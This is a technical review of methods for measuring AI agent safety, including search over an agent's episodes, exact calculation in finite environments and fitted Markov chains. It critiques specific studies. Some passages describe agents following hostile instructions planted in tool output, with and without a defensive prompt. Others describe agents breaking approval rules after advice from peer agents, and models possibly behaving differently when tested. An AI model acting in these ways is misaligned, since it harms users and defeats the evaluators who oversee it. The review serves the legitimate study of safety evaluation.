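Enumeration works best when a few outputs hold most of the relevant probability. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model reproduces passages from its training data, allowing a few small differences. They extended about 20 of the most probable partial texts at a time and added up the probabilities of the final texts that matched. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, this gave a guaranteed lower bound of about 1% on the probability of a match, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. The search took about as much compute as drawing 20 samples, which would contain no match about four times out of five. A memorised passage is an unusually favourable case because the model strongly prefers one wording.

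The effective number of possible outputs usually grows exponentially with length. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this growth with a branching factor B, the effective number of choices per token:

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their unpredictability, and N is their length in tokens. The effective number of outputs is Bᴺ. For models trained to follow instructions, they report branching factors as low as 1.2 at the start of an answer. If B stayed at 1.2, there would be about 340 effective outputs of 32 tokens, 80 million of 100 tokens and 10⁷⁹ of 1,000 tokens. B usually falls as the text gets longer, but even a branching factor of 1.05 gives about 10²¹ outputs of 1,000 tokens. An agent's episode can easily be longer than that.

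Limiting the search to likely tokens keeps the tree small but leaves much of the probability unexplored. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the model checker Storm to a truncated tree. At each step, the method keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. All other tokens lead to a single end state, which the method doesn't explore. The result is a lower bound on the probability that something eventually happens, such as a biased word appearing.

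The paper doesn't report how much of the total probability the truncated trees covered. If the limit k never applies, each step keeps at least a share α, so a tree of L tokens covers at least αᴸ:

| Test | α | Length in tokens | Guaranteed coverage if k never applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a novel | 0.9 | 5 | 59% |
| Gendered words | 0.8 | 5 | 33% |
| Readability | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6% |

For example, Storm calculated a 3.65% probability that Mistral-7B would produce wording associated with men within five tokens of "The player won because". Because coverage was only 33%, the true figure could be as high as 71%, and higher still if k had removed more tokens. The calculation took about 13 hours. A thousand samples of five tokens each would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, almost certainly in far less time. The paper describes its results as exact, which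 is correct for the truncated process but not for the model itself.

### Search across an agent's episodes

In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) extend tree search to agents that use tools. They argue that evaluators should measure safety by search rather than sampling, because a few sampled episodes can miss unlikely but dangerous actions. Their system, BOA, grows one tree for each of the agent's turns. It expands text four tokens at a time, covering varied openings first and then favouring branches that look unsafe. When a branch ends in a tool call, the environment runs the call and the result becomes the start of a new tree.

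A fixed probability cutoff would eventually exclude every long episode, so BOA uses a likelihood budget that depends on length. An episode r of n tokens is within the budget if

P(r) ≥ ε × Lₙ

where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of an episode that the agent generates, and ε is a small number chosen by the evaluator. The safety score is the probability of safe episodes within the budget divided by the probability of all episodes within the budget.

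This division removes the unexplored probability from the result. In the small tree with 0.90 safe, 0.01 unsafe and 0.09 unexplored, the score would be 0.90/0.91, or 0.989. The implied harm probability would be 1.1%, although the true value could be as high as 10%.

The likelihood budget can leave out even more of the harm. Suppose an agent refuses in one fixed wording half of the time and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely harmful replies of the same length. Lₙ is about 0.25. With ε = 0.001, only the refusal is within the budget, so the safety score is a perfect 1 even though the harm probability is 50%.

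Lin and colleagues ran BOA with four open-weight models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky agent tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per prompt. (The numbers they give for each risk category add up to 48, not 72.) Qwen2.5 32B had a mean safety score of 0.53 and Llama-3.1 70B had 0.52, a gap that is probably too small to rank them. The researchers chose the prompts to balance tasks where the models had earlier behaved safely with tasks where they had behaved unsafely, so these means do not estimate safety on the whole benchmark.

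They also scored the models on seven cases in which text from a tool contained hostile instructions, with and without a prompt telling the agent to ignore such instructions. The table shows those scores and the average cost over the 72 prompts.

| Model | Score without defence | Score with defence | Tokens per prompt | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.83 | 92,900 | 358 |
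| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.42 | 0.93 | 6,700 | 122 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 12,800 | 139 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1,100 | 190 |

The defence improved the score of every model, but with seven cases a single one can change the mean by up to 0.14.

The experiments don't show that search is better than sampling. Lin and colleagues say that BOA finds unsafe episodes that sampled evaluations miss, but they compared it with only one episode per prompt, in which the model always produced its most likely next token. They report that, for most models, BOA uses as many tokens as 10 to 20 samples. Fifteen ordinary sampled episodes would have about a 79% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs in 10% of episodes, and would also give an unbiased estimate of its rate. A test of the claim would compare BOA with repeated sampling that uses the same number of tokens.

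BOA relies heavily on sampling. If the budget runs out before a branch is finished, the system samples several continuations and averages the judge's scores. It also uses five 100-token samples to set each node's priority. The scores therefore have a sampling error, which the paper doesn't report. If the reported token counts include the priority samples, the 1,100 tokens per prompt for Llama-3.1 70B would cover only about two nodes.

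Two further assumptions affect how to interpret the scores. BOA counts a malformed tool call as safe because it can't do damage, which can make an incompetent agent look cautious. This probably doesn't explain the main difference between models, since Llama-3.1 8B made many invalid calls and still scored lowest. BOA also treats the environment's responses as fixed, so in the file-deletion example, a single test folder would stand for all folders, both those with another copy and those without.

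### What enumeration requires

All of these methods require the model's token probabilities at every step, which limits them to open-weight models and to developers testing their own models. They also depend on an accurate judge, because enumerating more of the tree doesn't correct the judge's errors. Overlooked harms can make the upper bound too low, and false alarms can make the lower bound too high.

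For agents, the evaluator must also restore the environment to the same state before trying each branch. Gonuguntla's rebuilt software episodes suggest that this is often possible for programming, but an evaluator can't take back an email sent to a real person. If the environment responds randomly, the evaluator also needs the probability of each response. Exact evaluation over states can merge different histories that lead to the same situation, whereas these searches treat each text separately.

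Useful upper bounds for agents may come mostly from branches that the evaluator can count as safe without reading them, such as those after a check in the file-deletion example. Similarly, if an agent can edit only a temporary copy of a folder until a person approves the changes, the evaluator can rule out damage to the original before approval without enumerating the edits.

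## What finite environments show and what they leave out

A small environment with listed states and known probabilities allows an exact answer, but only about an invented world. Such environments can settle some questions about agents and evaluation methods that ordinary benchmarks can't. Using them to forecast a deployed agent's behaviour requires several further assumptions, most of which have little evidence behind them.

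### Distance from the best possible policy

An agent that solves 79% of a benchmark's tasks may have done nearly as well as any agent could, or much worse. In a finite environment, the evaluator can find out by replacing the average over the agent's actions in backward induction with a maximum:

V\*_t(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V\*_(t+1)(s′)]

V\*_t(s) is the highest expected reward that any policy can earn from state s at step t. The agent's shortfall is V\*_t(s) minus the agent's own value. For harm, a minimum replaces the maximum.

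The best policy in the file-deletion example always checks for a backup and never gives up, so it succeeds with probability 1 and causes harm with probability 0. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.89, which is 0.11 below the best, and all of its 2% probability of harm is avoidable.

In other environments, some failures are unavoidable. Gross used the model checker Storm to compute the best attainable probability for each task, and on Frozen Lake's slippery ice no policy reaches the goal with a probability above 0.822. In the earlier experiment on that game, the trained policy fell into the water with a probability of 0.18, which is about as low as an agent can get if it keeps trying to reach the goal, so the four language models that almost always fell in could have done far better.

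In the 46-state coding task of Vatsa and Eiers, the policy found by dynamic programming took 29.94 minutes, and Claude's own choices took 8% to 10% longer. Opus 5.5 also estimated the task's probabilities from a one-page description, and a policy computed from those estimates again took 29.94 minutes. Claude therefore probably lost time by choosing badly, not by misjudging the probabilities.

The size of a shortfall depends on which policies the evaluator allows. The coding world contains facts that the agent can't observe directly. A policy that tracked how likely these facts were took 27.9 minutes, and one that knew them would take 18.82. The 29.94-minute standard is fair only for an agent that chooses from the listed state alone, as Claude did.

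### Where the difference between two agents arises

An exact calculation can also divide the difference between two agents among their individual decisions. Suppose agent C checks for a backup as often as B, with probability 0.95, but gives up after 5% of checks instead of 10%. Its success probability is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.9425, which is 0.0525 higher than A's.

Imagine a series of mixed agents that act like C for the first k steps and like A afterwards. With k = 0 the mixed agent is A, and with k = H it is C. Raising k by one changes the choice at a single step, and adding up these changes gives

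V(C) − V(A) = Σ_t Σ_s d_t(s) Σ_a [π_C(a | s) − π_A(a | s)] Q_t(s, a)

where d_t(s) is the probability that C is in state s at step t, and Q_t(s, a) is the expected score if the agent takes action a there and then behaves like A. Researchers call this identity the performance difference lemma.

| Decision | How often C reaches it | Shift in C's choices | Value of the shift | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
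| Check or delete at once | 1 | 0.05 towards checking | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.0050 |
| Delete or give up after a check | 0.95 | 0.05 towards deleting | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.0475 |

About 90% of C's gain in success comes from giving up less often, and its lower harm comes entirely from the first decision. The exact split depends on which agent's visits the evaluator uses. With A's visits and C's later choices, the contributions are 0.0075 and 0.0450. Sampled evaluation would need about 430 episodes of each agent just to detect the total difference.

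The lemma also explains why the share of correct choices can be a poor measure of a policy. An error counts in proportion to how often the agent reaches that state and how much worse the chosen action is there. Two of the networks that Gross tested chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both taxi jobs with probability 1, but the network that broke its fuel requirement chose optimally in 98.4% of states. In the coding world, Claude's choices matched the computed policy in 54% and 59% of states, yet the cost was only about a tenth higher.

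### Known answers for testing estimators

Researchers often test an estimator against scores from real episodes, which have errors of their own. In a finite environment, they can compare it with the true value. For instance, Agent A's harm probability is exactly 0.02, so they can calculate how often a 95% confidence interval from 20 episodes would contain it. The interval based on the normal approximation would contain it only 33% of the time, because two thirds of such samples contain no harm. The Wilson interval would contain it 94% of the time.

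Shihab and colleagues tested samplers this way. They wanted to draw customer-service episodes that satisfy all the rules, with the same relative probabilities that the agent gives them. In their main test, they listed all 10,922 possible outcomes, of which 60 were valid, and calculated the correct probability of each. They measured errors by total variation distance.

The best method that only blocked forbidden actions at each step had an error of 0.742, even though it had access to everything the agent had observed. A particle filter, which extends 64 partial episodes at once and copies the promising ones, had an error of 0.081. The calculated output probabilities of the researchers' own method matched the correct distribution to about 16 decimal places. A sample of 8,000 episodes from that method had an error of 0.0215, within the range of 0.0185 to 0.0314 expected from chance alone.

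Knowing the correct answer makes it possible to separate a method's bias from sampling noise, but it doesn't show that the method will work in larger environments. The exact method has to examine the tree of possible histories, which is practical here because an episode has at most six actions.

### Worlds that differ in one fact

A finite environment also lets a researcher change one fact and keep everything else the same. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) built pairs of simulated office tasks in which, for example, a payment has the required approval in one world and lacks it in the other. The agent chooses one of three scripts: check the requirement and then act, act directly, or do nothing. The program runs the same script in both worlds, so any difference in the outcome must come from the approval.

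Zhu used these pairs to measure how advice from other agents affects safety. Three agents discussed the task, and one sent a recommendation to a fourth, which made the choice. Zhu stored the recommendation, then repeated the choice with that recommendation, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. Across 960 combinations of task, model and repetition, the fourth agent broke a rule in 21.4% of cases with the recommendation, 5.0% with the neutral message and 1.0% with no message. But the recommendation also raised success in the harmless worlds to 96.5%, from 55.9% with no message. Almost all the extra violations followed advice to act directly.

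The design removes the environment's randomness but not the agent's. In a subset of 192 cases, the agent did not produce the same action across three runs with identical prompts in 14. Because the agent commits to a script before seeing any results, the test also can't show whether it would notice a missing approval and stop.

### From a small environment to a deployed agent

Suppose that an exact calculation gives agent A a harm probability of 2%. To conclude that A will do harm in about 2% of real requests, an evaluator has to accept five premises:

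1. The listed states contain everything that affects the agent's choices and their consequences.
2. The transition probabilities match those in real use.
3. The result does not depend on one particular wording of the prompt.
4. The model acts as it would outside a test.
5. The chosen environments represent the tasks that users will set.

Claims about an agent's safety in use need all five premises, but showing that an agent can fail takes much less. For example, a model that walks into the water with probability 0.96 is bad at that version of Frozen Lake, whatever it does elsewhere.

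The premise about states is doubtful because a deployed agent reads its whole transcript, whereas the models in Frozen Lake saw only a short description of their position. The evaluator may therefore have measured a different agent from the deployed one. Omitting a single fact from the state can also ruin the result. When Shihab and colleagues removed the outcome of an ownership check from their states, their method rejected every valid episode.

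Researchers can test whether the states are sufficient. If two histories in the same state lead to different actions or outcomes, the state is too coarse and they can split it. Vatsa and Eiers also prove a limit on how much an agent loses by basing its choices on merged states. If the lowest achievable cost after any given move differs by at most ε between situations merged into the same state, the agent loses at most 2ε per decision.

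The telephone-support data suggest that a list of states can cover nearly all new conversations. Only 2 of 965 test conversations reached a combination of facts that was absent from the training conversations. However, with a checklist and reasoning enabled, Qwen3.8-27B reached such a combination in 24 of 114 conversations. A list built from one agent's behaviour may not cover another's, so coverage needs to be checked for each agent.

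People who build environments also often have to guess the transition probabilities, and an environment can favour an agent simply because both rest on the same mistaken model. Vatsa and Eiers compared four versions of a planning program that decides whether a failed software test at Mozilla reveals a real fault. One version was the cheapest in a simulator that shared its assumptions, at $7.85 per failure. On 169 failures with recorded outcomes, it was the most expensive, at $16.18, while the other three cost between $14.16 and $14.98.

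A partial answer is to repeat the exact calculation with other probabilities, which requires no new queries to the agent if its states stay the same. Let c be the share of folders with no other copy. Agent A's harm probability is 0.10c and B's is 0.05c, so A does twice as much harm whatever the value of c. The success comparison is more fragile:

V(B) − V(A) = 0.05c − 0.005

B succeeds more often when c is above 10%, and A succeeds more often when it is below. Without knowing c, the evaluator can therefore rely on the harm comparison, but not on the success comparison or either agent's absolute harm rate. This check covers only the probabilities that the evaluator thinks to vary. If real deletions sometimes fail and the environment has no such outcome, changing c won't reveal the omission.

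Angell and colleagues tested paraphrases and showed that prompt wording can change a model's behaviour enormously, so an exact value for a single prompt may describe little beyond that prompt. The best solution is to calculate the value for many wordings and report the spread. Differences between conditions may also be more stable than absolute rates. When Zhu reworded the rules, removing the other agents' message reduced violations by 19.3 percentage points, compared with 18.6 points in a larger set of cases with the original wording. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one rewording in one set of tasks.

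Small environments may be especially vulnerable to a model that behaves differently when it is tested. A 4 × 4 grid with a request for a one-word answer looks much more like an exam than like someone's work, and calculating the result exactly can't correct for this.

In a finite environment, an evaluator could study this problem by keeping the states and probabilities the same, changing only the cues that suggest a test, and computing the resulting change in harm. A small change would be somewhat reassuring, although the model might respond to cues that the evaluator had not varied. No study of language agents in finite environments seems to have done this yet, so this premise still rests mostly on assumption.

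The choice of environments can hide failures completely. All six taxi networks in Gross's first experiment completed two jobs with probability 1. With three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. The two-job environment couldn't reveal this difference because its episodes ended after the second job. Gross suggests checking a policy on a whole family of environments, such as ones with different numbers of jobs. This would catch failures that depend on the number of jobs, but the evaluator still has to decide which features to vary.

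Even the direction of an effect can depend on the mix of tasks. In Zhu's main tasks, where the agent could find a safe route on its own, the message from other agents raised violations by 20.3 points compared with no message. In another set, where only the message explained how to check the requirement, it reduced violations by 10.0 points. If both effects held in deployment, the message would increase violations overall only if more than a third of tasks were of the first kind. Nobody knows that share, and Zhu states that the results do not estimate failure rates in deployed systems.

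### Exact values from too few environments

If an evaluator drew a few environments at random from those an agent will meet and calculated the agent's value exactly in each, this would remove the error from sampling episodes but not the error from sampling environments.

*SafetyDrift* recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and counted violations of its data-safety rules. The violation rate varied widely by task category, from 3% in debugging and 4% in system administration to 80% in data handling and 100% in research and communication. The unweighted average of the four rates is 47%.

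If these four categories were a random sample of the work people give to agents, the standard error of that average would be about 25 percentage points. Randomness between runs contributes only about one point, assuming the runs are independent. Computing exact rates for the same four categories would therefore leave the error almost unchanged, and a 95% interval based on four values would cover the whole range from 0 to 100%.

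Even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes a random sample and researchers choose finite environments for being small and convenient. It also can't account for kinds of work that are too complicated to put in a finite environment. For a claim about agents in general, adding an environment of a different type usually helps more than measuring the existing ones more precisely. One carefully checked environment may be enough for a claim about a single well-understood workflow, such as a company's refund process.

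### Markov chains fitted to real episodes

Researchers can also fit a small Markov chain to real episodes. They assign each step to one of a few states, count the agent's moves between each pair of states, and divide each count by the total number of moves out of the first state in the pair. The resulting transition probabilities are estimates, and the chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one.

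Fitting a Markov chain doesn't make the overall harm rate more precise. If every recorded episode has finished and the evaluator uses the raw counts, the chain's eventual harm probability is exactly the share of recorded episodes that contained a harm. The chain is useful for estimating other quantities, such as the risk within the next five steps or the risk from the agent's present state, but those estimates depend on the Markov assumption.

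The file-deletion example shows how it can fail. Suppose that the only state before the end of an episode is "undecided", whether or not the agent has checked for a backup. On average, 1,000 episodes of agent A contain 1,900 decisions, of which 900 are checks that lead back to "undecided" and 20 lead to harm. The chain correctly gives an eventual harm probability of 2%. Within two actions it gives

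(20/1,900) × (1 + 900/1,900) = 1.55%

although A never takes more than two actions and the true figure is 2%. It also gives a 2% risk to an agent that has just checked, when the true risk is 0.

Three studies that fitted chains to agents' episodes treated this assumption very differently.

*SafetyDrift* tested the assumption that an agent's next state depends only on its current one, and found that it did not hold. Chains based on the last one, two or three states predicted the next state correctly 75.3%, 81.6% and 83.6% of the time, and a statistical test rejected the one-state chain (p < 0.001). Part of this apparent dependence on earlier states may come from pooling different kinds of tasks, since an agent's recent states indicate which kind it is doing.

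The failure made no difference to the paper's alarm, which warns when the predicted risk passes a threshold. On 72 test runs, the alarm caught 94.7% of violations and gave false warnings on 11.8% of safe runs, whether it used one past state or two. An alarm only has to put the risk on the correct side of the threshold, so this result doesn't show that the predicted probabilities are accurate.

The paper's claim that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised follows from its choice of states. The chain has a final state for a violation but none for a task that ended safely, so it treats finished runs as if they could continue forever. Of the 357 recorded runs, 186 contained a violation, so a chain fitted to the raw counts with a second final state for safe completion would give a 52% probability of eventual violation.

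*Measuring the Unmeasurable* builds two checks into its method. One compares a chain that remembers one state with a chain that remembers two, using the Akaike information criterion:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that each fitted chain assigns to the data, and k is its number of free parameters. The method keeps the simpler chain if the result is positive. With five intermediate states, a chain that remembers two of them has about 120 more parameters, so the method chooses it only if it raises ℓ by more than that. With few episodes, the method may therefore keep the simpler chain even if memory matters.

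The other check fits the chain to half of the episodes and compares the predicted time to success with the times in the other half. This is a good test because it examines the quantity that the chain is meant to predict. None of the seven controlled sets of traces showed a significant mismatch, and the predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded by a given step differed by at most 5.3 percentage points. The paper leaves real episodes from SWE-bench and τ-bench for future work, so the evidence doesn't yet cover the benchmarks that most developers use.

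Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) fitted Markov chains for simulated household robots and self-driving cars in *ProbGuard*. They name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results but report no test of it. Their statistical guarantee on the estimated probabilities doesn't cover error from badly chosen states. Guaranteeing those probabilities to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would take at least 185 runs, and they used 30 per scenario.

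They also smooth the household counts by adding one to every permitted transition, so that unseen events don't get a probability of zero. If an agent has left a state 30 times without harm and four next states are possible, one of them unsafe, smoothing gives the unsafe step a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. So few runs are not enough to distinguish a 3% risk from one in a million.

The chains were still useful for triggering warnings. In the household tests, the researchers' system warned the agent whenever the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90%. Unsafe outcomes fell from 40.6% to 14.1%, while task completion fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. These results support using fitted chains to decide when to intervene, but not treating their output as a measured probability of harm, especially for rare harms.

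### The argument that agent safety can't be verified

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. Their proof builds an agent that is as hard to predict as an arbitrary computer program:

1. Take any harmless program p with an input x, and a dangerous program q.
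2. Build an agent that asks a computer to run p on x, waits for the result, then asks it to run q and stops.
3. This agent runs the dangerous program exactly when p finishes.
4. An algorithm that could predict danger for every agent could therefore predict whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

The paper extends the argument to filters that block dangerous requests and to certificates of safety. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a random agent is equivalent to a deterministic one that receives random numbers as part of its input.

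The proof requires that p might run forever. In a finite environment with a bounded horizon, every tool call returns one of the listed results, and the episode stops after at most H actions. If p takes too long, the result is "timed out", and the evaluator uses backward induction to calculate what the agent does next. The unsafe event is also a listed state, such as the loss of the only copy of a folder, so the evaluator doesn't need to recognise every program that behaves like q.

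Franco and Gershenson accept that safety is decidable when the context, the values and the running time are all bounded. They show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. They measure difficulty relative to the size of a compact description of the agent, while dynamic programming takes time in proportion to the number of states. A short description can produce an enormous number of states, so their result is consistent with dynamic programming being fast on small environments.

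The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. For example, an agent with read-only access to a folder can't delete it, no matter how unpredictable its programs are. Sampling still works for estimating how often an agent does harm within a time limit.

Avoiding the theorem does limit what an exact result can establish. A calculation for 50 steps doesn't show what happens at step 51, just as the two-job test didn't show what the taxi networks would do with a third job. An exact result for one agent also doesn't carry over to a group, because agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as Franco and Gershenson show.
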